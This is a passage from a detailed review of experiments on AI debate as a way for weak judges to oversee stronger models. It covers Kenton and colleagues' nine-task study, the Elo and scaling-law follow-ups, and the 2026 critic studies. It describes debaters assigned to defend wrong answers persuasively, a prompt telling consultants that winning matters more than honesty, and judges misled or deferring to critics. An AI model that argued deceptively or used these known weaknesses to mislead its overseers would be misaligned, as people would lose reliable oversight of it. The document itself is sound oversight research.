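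Arcadia Alignment's null result for a stronger critic conflicts with preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, in which debates with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues took this as a sign that the critic must train too. Both findings could hold if a fixed critic is good enough against arguments selected from a few dozen samples, but not against a proposer trained for a whole run to get past it. Arcadia Alignment's small sample could also have hidden a modest benefit, and selection can only find arguments that the model already produces. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an inference-only study, found that removing rebuttals hardly mattered, but for similar reasons it does not treat that result as evidence that rebuttals are useless in training.

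The objection is strongest for closed multiple-choice tasks, where prompted debaters have done worst. The training runs on multiple-choice questions all used QuALITY, and the later runs let the model propose its own solution. None of these runs trained debaters to argue over fixed answers to a question with no hidden text.

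## Nine tasks with weak language-model judges, 2024

In the widest test of prompted debaters on closed questions, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared debate, consultancy and direct answering on nine tasks, with four judges of different strengths. When the debaters could quote a passage that the judge could not see, three of the four judges were more accurate with debate than when answering unaided. On closed tasks, debate helped one judge slightly, made no clear difference to another and made the other two less accurate.

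Kenton and colleagues looked beyond QuALITY because Khan and colleagues' results with quotations alone and with extra rounds suggested that debaters gain little on that dataset by exposing an opponent's mistakes. People who supervise a far more capable system may also lack a program to verify its evidence. Kenton and colleagues expected the long-run gap between people and such systems to include mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, so they chose tasks in those areas.

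### The tasks

Each task had 128 questions with two answer options.

| Type | Task | Questions | Wrong option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden passage | QuALITY | Long stories | From Khan and colleagues' question set |
| Hidden passage | BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on Wikipedia articles | The opposite answer |
| Hidden passage | GPQA with explanation | Very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation as the passage | Random |
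| Closed | GPQA | The same kind of question without the explanation | Random |
| Closed | MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | Random |
| Closed | TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Random |
| Closed | GSM8K | School mathematics problems | A program that computes a wrong result |
| Closed | PrOntoQA | Logic puzzles | The correct reasoning with statements negated |
| Images | MMMU | College-level questions with pictures | Random |

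In one mathematics problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the task is to work out how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. The options are two short Python programs, and the correct one returns five hours. To make each pair, the team had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 programs for the problem, then ran them to find one that gave the known answer and one that did not. Gemini 1.0 Pro also served as a judge, so it may have rated some wrong programs as plausible for the same reason it generated them.

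A PrOntoQA puzzle lists rules and facts, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks whether a statement like "Fae is not herbivorous" follows. The options are two chains of reasoning, a correct one and a wrong one that the team made by swapping "is" and "is not" in the correct one. The honest debater can refute the wrong chain by pointing to a line that contradicts the stated rules, so this task is the closest to the 2018 description of a debate that narrows to one checkable step.

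### How the debates ran

In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, the only judge that could process images.

Debates lasted three rounds, with both sides writing simultaneously and a limit of 150 words per turn. Debaters were prompted to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument in the second round and to answer the opponent's criticisms in the third. For each turn, the model wrote four drafts, each with private notes hidden from the judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro then picked the most persuasive draft. Each debate therefore took 30 model calls before judging.

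The study used about five million model calls, or roughly 4,300 for each of its 1,152 questions. These calls covered many protocols, judges and variations, but each comparison within a single task still used only 128 questions.

By default, judges answered without writing out any reasoning, both after a debate and when unaided. In most experiments, the team ran each question twice with the options swapped and averaged the results.

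### Results by judge

The table compares debate with the unaided baseline.

| Judge | Hidden passage | Closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On hidden-passage tasks, every judge did best with the full text. Even Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, could evidently learn something from an article, though it learned nothing measurable from a debate about it. Kenton and colleagues concluded that judges should be given the information directly when possible. Khan and colleagues had found on QuALITY that judges did better with a debate than unaided, but worse than with the source. The results on these tasks extend that pattern to other texts and models.

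The hidden text mattered less on some of these tasks than on others. One BoolQ question asks whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both debaters quoted the article's statement that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. The dishonest debater argued that this makes the cystic duct part of the common bile duct and therefore the same thing. The honest one replied that two ducts must be distinct to join. A language model may well know the anatomy already. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that judges may not need the article to answer BoolQ questions, so a debate can add less there than on a story the judge has never seen.

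The picture task involved no capability gap, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was both debater and judge. Debate did not differ significantly from direct answering (p = 0.11). According to the main text, consultancy did significantly worse than both debate and direct answering, but according to an appendix, the difference between debate and consultancy lacked the low p-value seen on the other task types. The evidence for the headline claim that debate beat consultancy on all tasks is therefore weakest on this task.

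### The same questions with and without a text

GPQA appeared both with and without the expert's explanation as a hidden passage, and both versions draw on the same pool of questions. Comparing them is therefore the most direct test of what a hidden passage contributes. If debate beats the unaided judge only when the explanation is included, the benefit comes from having something to quote, not from the subject or difficulty of the questions.

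Kenton and colleagues plotted both versions but did not discuss the comparison in their text. The comparison could reveal only a large difference. Under the assumptions used earlier for 128 paired questions, each version's gain has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the difference between them has a margin of about 10 points.

The explanation also changes two things at once, since it tells the debaters the correct answer, which they might not work out themselves, and lets them prove what they say with verified quotations. Unlike a long story, an expert's explanation of the right answer contains few or no lines that seem to support the wrong option, so a judge might need only to notice whose answer the quotations match. A version in which debaters read the explanation but could not verify quotations from it would separate the effect of knowing the answer from the effect of being able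 to prove it. Those debaters would know more than the judge but still have to persuade by argument, which is closer to the situation that worries people about advanced AI systems.

### How much can p = 0.037 carry?

The result for GPT-3.5 is the study's only significant advantage for debate over direct answering on closed tasks. Its p-value of 0.037 comes from a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps the judge's results with and without a debate on some questions, then recalculates the average difference. The test repeats this 10,000 times, so the p-value means that about 370 repetitions produced a difference at least as large as the observed one.

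This comparison covered four judges. If debate had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value of 0.037 or lower would be 1 − 0.963⁴, or about 14%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies GPT-3.5's p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.15. Holm's method is less strict and multiplies the smallest of the four p-values by four, the next by three, and so on. Gemini 1.0 Pro had a higher p-value than GPT-3.5, so the multiplier for GPT-3.5 is at least two. Its corrected value is therefore at least 0.074, and the result is not significant at the 5% level under either method.

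Even without a correction, p = 0.037 is modest evidence that debate made a difference. Under common assumptions, the data are at most about three times as likely if debate made a difference as if it did not, based on the bound 1/(−e·p·ln p).

The gain is also probably small. If debate changed GPT-3.5's verdict on a fifth of the 640 closed questions, p = 0.037 corresponds to a gain of just under 4 percentage points, and p = 0.1 to a difference of about 3. If the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro also favored debate, the two judges may have benefited about equally, even though only one result is statistically significant. Two small gains would be somewhat better evidence than one, but the results would not be independent because both judges answered the same questions.

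For the closed question-answering tasks, Kenton and colleagues regarded GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges and concluded that debate helped them slightly or not at all. They set aside Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was no weaker than the debaters, and Gemma 7B because it was probably too weak to benefit much from any protocol.

The purpose of the study justifies setting aside Gemini 1.5 Pro, but setting aside Gemma 7B is harder to justify. The main sign that Gemma 7B was too weak is its poor results, and scalable oversight is meant for cases where the gap between judge and debater is wide. One defense is that developers may never need to bridge such a gap in one step. In the comments on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the safety team's August 2024 summary of its work, a member of the team wrote that he would want to build up alignment in stages, keeping the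 gap between debaters and judge fairly small. On that plan, a failure with Gemma 7B matters less, but each stage depends on the modest gains seen with the stronger judges.

The loss with Gemini 1.5 Pro still helps show how debate affects a judge that already does well without it. Answering directly, the model got 84% of the closed questions right. In a debate, it read three rounds of equally polished arguments for the right and wrong answers, with each turn chosen for persuasiveness from four drafts. Since the model could already answer most questions correctly, the debate had more chances to mislead it than to correct it.

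### A handicap for the consultant

Debate beat consultancy on closed tasks. Earlier studies had shown this only with hidden text. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which reviews this and earlier experiments, notes that the advantage holds when the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. Two other features of the design may have increased this advantage.

Length could partly explain the difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy. Earlier experimenters had doubled the consultant's word limit, but Kenton and colleagues did not, so a judge could read 900 words of argument in a debate and only 450 from a consultant. Length probably explains little of the difference, since judges were not significantly less accurate after one-round debates of 300 words than after three-round debates.

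The consultant's and debater's prompts also differed, and the study did not test the effect of this difference. The consultant's prompt contained the advice that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty" and an instruction to reflect on why it must not concede. The debater's prompt contained neither. Khan and colleagues had seen debaters concede when defending a false answer to an exam question, so the missing instructions could have made dishonest debaters easier to defeat than dishonest consultants. That would inflate debate's advantage over consultancy and raise accuracy in debates generally, which makes debate's weak results against direct answering more striking.

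A consultant could still fail despite the advice. In one example from TruthfulQA, the consultant claimed that a program had beaten a professional Go player in 1996. The judge had no text to check, but it could ask for details that a true account would have included: the names of the program and the player, and a source. The consultant named a program called Handtalk but no opponent, then suggested that records from that era were hard to find. The judge treated the evasion as a reason to reject the claim.

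### Changing the settings

Kenton and colleagues varied the procedure to see whether the weak results came from a poor choice of settings. Almost nothing mattered.

Cutting debates and consultancies from three rounds to one had no significant effect. Khan and colleagues found the same on QuALITY, but the result is stronger evidence against the theory of debate on closed tasks. When the passage is hidden from the judge, the opening round can already include the decisive quotation. Closed tasks have no hidden passage to quote, so the later rounds, which contain all the rebuttals, should help if refutation works as the theory requires. Having debaters take turns within each round instead of writing simultaneously also made no significant difference, even though it gave the second speaker the last word.

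In the preprint, Kenton and colleagues wrote that picking the best of four drafts, instead of using a single one, seemed to make the debater more persuasive without making the judge significantly more accurate. They called this a mildly negative sign, because choosing persuasive drafts crudely imitates what training on the judge's verdicts would do.

Letting judges reason in writing before they answered brought no consistent benefit and sometimes reduced accuracy. This surprised the team, which suspected that weak judges followed their own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the transcript. A debate might help a judge on mathematics questions merely by showing it some worked steps, which an unaided judge lacks if it must answer at once. If that effect were large, written reasoning should have helped the unaided judge too. It did not do so consistently, though the results come from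 models of 2023 and 2024, before developers trained models extensively to reason at length.

The order of the answers affected individual verdicts. Judges often favored the first or the second option regardless of content, and they did so more in debates than under other protocols. Averaging over both orders prevents this bias from favoring the correct answer, but a judge that chooses by position is still right only half the time. If a judge does this on a tenth of the questions and gets 85% of the rest right, its accuracy over both orders is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 50%, or 81.5%. A stronger position bias in debates could therefore lower debate's accuracy by a few points relative to direct answering, which is about the size of the effects in dispute.

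### Persuasive debaters and unmoved judges

The theory of debate predicts that better debaters will make judges more accurate. To test this, Kenton and colleagues matched five debaters against each other: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro using the best of four drafts. Each debate had only opening arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 pairings spread equally over the tasks, and the team calculated Elo ratings from the results.

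On hidden-passage tasks, judges were more accurate when debaters had higher ratings. On closed tasks, both ratings and judge accuracy varied much less between debaters. Arguing for the correct answer was usually easier, especially on closed tasks, but on those tasks the advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill. Khan and colleagues had found that it grew with skill on QuALITY.

A judge that relied mostly on its own knowledge would produce a narrow range of ratings like this one. If the judge always recognised the right answer and ignored the arguments, every debater would win when it had the correct side and lose when it had the wrong one. Since each debater gets the correct side about half the time, all of them would win about half their debates and receive about the same rating, however well they argued. Kenton and colleagues offered a related explanation, that judges depend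 more on debaters for information the judges cannot get themselves.

The flat result on closed tasks is weak evidence against the theory because the judge was at least as capable as every debater, so the experiment did not test a judge that needed a stronger model's help. But a second version with Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge gave somewhat similar results, even though the two strongest debaters were more capable than that judge. Noise may also have hidden a trend. If 512 was the total number of pairings, closed tasks accounted for about 280, or fewer than 30 for each pair of debaters.

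Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest. The team speculated that the judges preferred text from their own model family. If so, the ratings measure a debater's resemblance to the judge as well as its skill.

### When the stronger model chooses its side

A developer training a model on a judge's verdicts would more likely let the model choose its own answer than assign one, and would want the judge to reject wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues therefore compared open consultancy with a new protocol, open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer the model prefers and an opponent defends the other.

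The team reused its existing transcripts instead of running new conversations. It recorded which answer Gemini 1.5 Pro chose when asked directly, with the article in view on hidden-passage tasks, and sorted the transcripts by that choice. A consultancy counted as open if the consultant had argued for the chosen answer. In each debate, the debater with that answer became the protagonist. Overall accuracy in open debate is therefore essentially the same as in ordinary debate, and the new information is how accuracy differs between questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. The model chose correctly on 88% of hidden-passage questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of picture questions.

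In open consultancy, the consultant convinced judges about equally often whether its chosen answer was right or wrong, so their accuracy was high when it was right and low when it was wrong. In open debate, judges followed the stronger model's choice less often. Their accuracy was somewhat lower than in consultancy when that choice was right and much higher when it was wrong.

An example with invented acceptance rates shows how this can make debate less accurate overall. The stronger model chooses the right answer on 84 of 100 closed questions. A judge who accepts the consultant's answer 95% of the time, right or wrong, is correct on about 81 questions but catches fewer than one of the 16 errors. With an opponent present, the same judge accepts right answers 85% of the time and wrong ones 60% of the time. It catches more than six of the errors but is correct on only about 78 questions. Because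 right choices outnumber wrong ones by 84 to 16, the judge must gain more than five points of accuracy on wrong choices to offset each point lost on right ones. In the actual study, open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than open debate on hidden-passage tasks. On the other tasks, the two were about level for the strongest judge, while weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

Debate has a built-in advantage over open consultancy when the stronger model chooses the wrong answer. Because there are only two options, the model's opponent in a debate defends the correct answer, while in open consultancy nobody does. But a judge could benefit from this without any skill. A judge who ignored both debaters and chose at random would catch half of the model's errors, far more than a judge who almost always trusts the consultant.

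A better measure is how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. This difference is zero for the coin-tosser, and it was close to zero in open consultancy. It was positive in open debate, so those judges did distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent. They lost only a little accuracy on the questions that the protagonist got right and gained much more on the others.

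On closed tasks, judges may have used their own knowledge to reject wrong answers. A weak model that answers alone will also agree with a strong one more often when the strong one is right. Testing this explanation requires the unaided judge's accuracy on the questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got wrong, but Kenton and colleagues compared the two open protocols only with each other. Without that control, the result shows that an opponent stops judges from deferring to a mistaken adviser, but not whether judges learned anything from the debate.

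The comparison has two further limits. First, the questions that a strong model gets wrong are probably harder than average. The team used this to explain why judges did worse when a consultant had chosen a wrong answer than when it had been assigned one. Second, no consultant or debater was told that it was defending its own choice. A model that believed its answer might argue differently from one instructed to win.

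### Judges who overlooked the refutation

To find out why debates failed, the team read 24 debates on closed tasks in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, had picked the wrong answer. Half were on PrOntoQA puzzles and half were on TruthfulQA questions.

In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error. Poor arguments by the honest debater explained only the remaining one. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's reasoning, but the judge did not act on it. These debates had produced the specific refutation of a specific false step that the 2018 proposal requires, and the judge could check that step against rules printed in the question.

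Failures on TruthfulQA had more varied causes. Six of the 12 questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by adopting a reading that suited its answer. In two cases the honest debater argued badly, and in two others the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. In one case the judge made a logical error, and one question could not be settled without outside information. The ambiguous cases resemble the questions of interpretation that troubled Parrish and colleagues. They may reflect problems with the questions more than with the judge, because a "wrong" verdict on an ambiguous question can be reasonable.

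The team looked only at failures, so the analysis cannot show how often a clear refutation succeeded. It also does not show whether the judge would have answered the same puzzles correctly alone, so it is unclear whether the debates misled the judge or merely failed to help it. The judge was the same model as the debaters, so the honest debater could find an error that another copy of the model missed while judging. This points to a problem with the task of judging rather than with the model's grasp of logic.

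### Are the judges tuned for the wrong job?

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate. One of their two main reasons was that they had not yet tested trained debaters, and the later runs at Google DeepMind partly support this optimism. But the stand-ins for training that Kenton and colleagues did test, more persuasive drafts and extra rounds for rebuttal, did not improve accuracy.

Their other reason is that few language models have had much practice in weighing two opposing cases. Developers tune models to answer questions directly, because users mostly ask questions and development benchmarks mostly pose them. A judge might therefore perform below its ability after a debate but at its best in the unaided baseline. If this hypothesis is right, some of the null results on closed tasks are due to the judge's lack of practice and would disappear after a little training in judging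 debates.

Judges preferred one answer position more strongly in debates than elsewhere, which suggests they had trouble with the format. Two other findings fit this explanation. Gemma 7B could use an article but not a debate about it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as a judge, missed logical flaws that it had pointed out as a debater.

Other findings fit this explanation less well. Three of the four judges used debate transcripts effectively when the transcripts contained verified quotations, so the format was not a general obstacle for them. Unfamiliarity with it could still have hurt their results without being noticed, because new evidence about an unread text helps a judge so much. Showing the judges six worked examples did not significantly improve their results. Examples in a prompt are a weak substitute for training, and the extra length caused its own problems, since Gemma 7B stopped giving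 valid answers after debates on three of the tasks. But if judges only needed to learn what was expected of them, the stronger ones should have improved somewhat.

Another, simpler explanation for the results on closed tasks is that a judge without the relevant knowledge, and with no way to look it up, may find a false claim as well supported as a true one. Practice in judging would not supply that knowledge, so it would help more on a task like PrOntoQA, where the judge has all the information it needs but reasons badly, than on GPQA, where the dispute may depend on a fact of chemistry.

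By August 2024, the safety team was working on "training our LLM judges to be better proxies of human judges", according to a reader's quotation under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. This is a different aim from making judges accurate, since a faithful proxy would copy people's mistakes. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, reported that most of the team's effort in oversight research went into debate experiments it had not yet published.

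A judge trained on the correct answers to debated questions may simply become better at the subject, so a proper test of the hypothesis must also train an unaided judge on the same answers. Radhakrishnan's 2023 experiment with Claude 2 did this, and training widened debate's lead over the unaided baseline, which supports the hypothesis for hidden passages. On closed tasks, the experimenters would also need to change the debaters after training the judge. Otherwise, the judge could learn how one particular model sounds when it defends a falsehood, and score well without following the argument.

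## Mathematics, code and logic: when a critic helps a weak judge, 2024 to 2026

After the weak results on closed tasks in 2024, researchers kept testing debate in mathematics, code and logic, where answers can be checked with an answer key or a program. Follow-up experiments that still used two fixed answers found little new benefit. In 2026, one group had models write their own answers and let a critic choose whether to object. This form of debate helped some weak judges but not others.

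### Better debaters, no better judges

A small follow-up to the study by Kenton and colleagues, posted on an online forum, used only GSM8K school mathematics problems. The experimenters generated 100 wrong answers with worked solutions and set them against the correct ones. Seven models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued in single-turn debates before four judges. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the unaided baseline. Judges were no more accurate when the debaters had higher Elo ratings, unlike in the hidden-passage experiments of Khan and colleagues.

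The ratings are a poor measure of how well these debaters reason. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last of the seven, and GPT-4o ranked itself fifth when it was the judge. Both GPT judges ranked the older GPT-3.5 Turbo first. Some judges may have favored their own model family, and capable debaters may have argued only weakly for wrong answers, as Khan and colleagues had seen on exam questions. The flat result is therefore weak evidence about how much a debater with better mathematical skills could help a judge.

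Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested 13 models and treated debate as a contest between the judge and the debaters, which the judge wins by picking the correct answer. They gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater, and compared both with its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' replies. Debates lasted three rounds and covered 20 questions from each of four datasets. On TruthfulQA, a closed task, models with higher Arena ratings were better judges but no better at making judges choose wrongly.

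Engels and colleagues found this promising because it suggests that a good overseer can withstand very persuasive debaters. But if better debaters had helped judges find the truth, as the 2018 proposal predicts, debater ratings would have fallen as debaters became more capable. Flat ratings mean better debaters neither harmed nor helped. The rise in judge ratings is also hard to attribute to debate, because more capable models already know more of the answers and the study compared judges with each other, not with the same judges working alone.

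Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model rated 400 points above the overseer, using intermediate models as stepping stones where they help. The estimate for debate was 51.7%, barely above chance, compared with 9.4% to 13.5% for the study's three other oversight games. The researchers point out that a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. The sample was also only 20 questions, so a judge with a true accuracy of 75% could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95%. Pooling many pairs of models reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, because every pair faced the same questions.

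### Two wrong answers and a confident debate

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported debates in which debaters were not assigned answers to defend. GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B as judge. The debaters wrote solutions to problems from BigCodeBench+, a partly repaired set of Python tasks graded by automatic tests, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Either one proposer faced a critic, or two proposers argued about their solutions. The judge could accept or reject all the solutions. In the matched consultancies, the same number of proposers explained their solutions without any exchange.

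Two datasets, two model families, one or two proposers, and one or four drafts per speech gave 16 comparisons. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11, tied in four and won one. The win came on ARC-AGI with a single GPT-5-mini proposer:

| Drafts per speech | Judge accuracy, debate | Judge accuracy, consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 72.6% | 78.0% |
| Best of four | 80.1% | 75.0% |

The p-value for the 5.1-point win is below 0.01, so its 95% interval lies within about 1 to 9 points. One win in 16 attempts is weak evidence by itself. The 10.5-point swing in debate's favor between the two rows is stronger evidence (p < 0.001), and the Qwen models showed an 8.8-point swing on the same puzzles. On the coding tasks with one proposer, however, better drafts helped consultancy about two points more than debate.

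The comparison least favorable to debate was with judges who saw the solutions but no speeches. These judges were significantly more accurate on the coding tasks than judges of either kind of debate (p < 0.001), and on ARC-AGI they matched the best of the other formats. Weak judges benefited from seeing a stronger model's solution, but speeches about it gave them no measurable further benefit.

Debate did harm by making judges accept wrong solutions. When two GPT-5-mini proposers debated their code, the judge accepted 90% of wrong solutions, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% with no speeches. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. Even with only 100 such cases, the margin of error would be about 11 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. Elasky and Nakasako blamed credulous judges. Two debaters who confidently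 answer each other's objections give the impression that one of them must be right.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, later blamed faulty tests instead. One task asks for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the test's expected answer is nine. Two debaters write code that returns ten, the judge accepts both, and the test marks all three as wrong. The group reviewed the 1,140 original tasks again and changed 768, about twice as many as it had found faulty before the February experiment.

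Faulty tests probably explain part of the 90%. But consultancy used the same tests, so they would hurt debate more only if debate made judges better at recognising valid code. The group abandoned the benchmark and did not report rerunning the comparison on the repaired tasks. Faulty tests also can't explain debate's losses on ARC-AGI, where a solution is correct only if it matches the target grid.

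### A critic who may agree

The May 2026 paper by Elasky and colleagues kept one proposer and one critic but used more capable models and harder problems. The proposer writes a solution. The critic, a second copy of the same model, reads it, decides whether to agree, and gives reasons. Each then takes two more turns, and a weaker model from the same family labels the solution correct or incorrect.

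The main comparison is open consultancy, in which the proposer explains its solution with no critic. In an answer-only condition, the judge sees the problem and the solution without any explanation. This is the closest condition to the unaided baseline, although the judge still sees the stronger model's solution. In a fourth condition, the judge sees the solution and the critic's opening speech, but no later speeches.

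The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+, which hidden tests grade, and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Most proposed solutions were correct, so a judge who accepted everything would have looked fairly accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to accepting correct solutions and rejecting wrong ones. If a judge accepts A correct solutions, rejects R wrong ones and makes E errors of either kind, then

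macro-F1 = ½ · [2A / (2A + E) + 2R / (2R + E)].

A perfect judge scores 1. The table also includes olympiad-style mathematics problems. The group added these in June 2026, when it rewrote its post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
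| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

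On logic and code, three pairings gained 14 to 16 points over consultancy, and all three intervals exclude zero. The other two pairings showed no clear gain, with intervals of −0.9 to +3.7 points for gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight models) and −3.4 to +3.1 for the smaller Qwen pair. Both intervals are narrow enough to rule out gains close to those of the other three pairings.

Most of the gain over consultancy came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of all cases in which the judge accepted a wrong solution fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share in which it rejected a correct one hardly changed. A developer who trained a model on these verdicts would reward it for wrong solutions less often.

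### When the critic is the better classifier

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it can tell correct solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can alone, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of accepting them on trust.

An invented example shows why it matters that the critic is more accurate than the judge. A proposer writes 100 solutions, of which 60 are correct. The judge alone accepts 54 of the correct ones and rejects 20 of the 40 wrong ones, so 74 of its verdicts are right. A strong critic agrees with 57 of the correct solutions and objects to 34 of the wrong ones, so it is right on 91, and a judge that copies it gains 17 percentage points in accuracy. If the critic is only as accurate as the judge, it also gets 74 right, and copying it gains nothing.

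In the second case, the judge can gain by checking the critic's objections. Suppose this weaker critic objects to ten wrong solutions and five correct ones, all of which the judge would have accepted. The judge starts from its own verdicts and tests each objection. If it confirms eight of the ten sound objections and wrongly accepts one of the five unsound ones, its total rises from 74 to 81. So a critic can help without an overall lead if the judge checks well, or without any checking if its lead is large. In principle, a large lead and good checking are not both necessary, even if they went together in these experiments.

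The evidence for the critic's lead is strong within this small set. The error rates that Elasky and colleagues report for critics make it possible to calculate each critic's macro-F1 and subtract that of the answer-only judge:

| Pairing | Critic's lead over the judge | Gain from the critic's opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | about +19 points | +18.5 |
| Gemini, logic | about +18 | +17.7 |
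| Claude Opus, logic | about +12 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | about +1 | +2.3 |
| gpt-oss, code | about −6 | −1.6 |

The gain closely follows the critic's lead. Simpler measures of capability did not predict when a critic would help. For instance, every debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two whose critics did not help. Five pairings are too few to separate the effect of the critic's lead from that of other differences between the models and tasks, and Elasky and colleagues call the pattern a hypothesis.

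### Checking or copying

To see what judges did with a critic's claims, the group had Claude Opus read verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own derivation or test. In one example, a program must build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. When the Qwen judge saw only the program, it reran the sample inputs and accepted it. The critic then pointed out that the sum can never be smaller than 2n − 1. For three nodes the minimum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program reports that it can also build trees with sums of 3 and 4. The judge worked through the point, came up with its own input that made the program fail, and rejected the program.

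The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. A critic noted that a program fails when n is 0, but the judge made a table of test cases, wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for n = 0, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

In the three pairings that gained, the reviewer found checking in 78% to 100% of correct verdicts. The rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one for gpt-oss, and from 61–67% to 25–53% for the smaller Qwen pair. The drop for gpt-oss is much larger than the uncertainty of 10 to 13 points in each rate, but no human checked the reviewer's labels.

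These rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't measure whether a judge resists a mistaken critic. In the June post, the judge in the successful Qwen pair had a recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. For gpt-oss, which had supposedly stopped checking, recall fell less, from 0.903 to 0.564. The critic's mistakes probably fall on harder problems, and the group warns against comparing the pairs for that reason. But a judge that supposedly checks nearly everything should not follow a wrong critic this often. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the group conceded that judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion.

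The evidence is therefore stronger for the condition that the critic be better than the judge at classifying solutions. That condition can by itself explain which pairings gained, and the gpt-oss judge was unlikely to improve by adopting the opinion of a critic that classified solutions worse than it did. Testing the role of checking would require pairing a strong critic with a judge that doesn't check, or a judge that checks well with a critic no better than itself.

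### How much of the gain is a weak baseline?

When the judge got better at working without a critic, debate's lead shrank. Elasky and colleagues reran the verdicts of the larger Qwen pair on code with a simpler judge prompt, a larger judge, or both:

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 points |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 |
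| 122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 (p = 0.12) |

The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defense and find a concrete input on which the program fails, and some judges invented one. One judge claimed that a program would overwrite the end of a list, although the line before the supposed bug prevents this. About half of the original 14-point lead therefore came from a prompt that hurt the smaller judge's performance when no critic was present, and the group considers 7.3 points the more reliable estimate. The simpler prompt did not make debate useful for gpt-oss, where it lowered scores in every format.

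The 122B judge is the same model as the critic, so the critic can offer little beyond a second look at the solution. The lead nearly disappears with this judge, which supports the idea that debate's value depends on the gap between critic and judge. It also means that debate lost little when the judge was weaker, which is encouraging for oversight.

In mathematics, whether debate helps depends on the baseline. The gpt-oss pair scored six points higher with debate than with consultancy, which the group counts as a success. But the judge did just as well when it saw only the answer (0.750 against 0.746). The proposer's explanations had persuaded it to accept wrong answers, and the critic only offset this effect. The smaller Qwen judge did five points worse with full debate than with the answer alone. Only the larger Qwen pair improved on both baselines, by about 16 points over consultancy and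 five over the answer alone.

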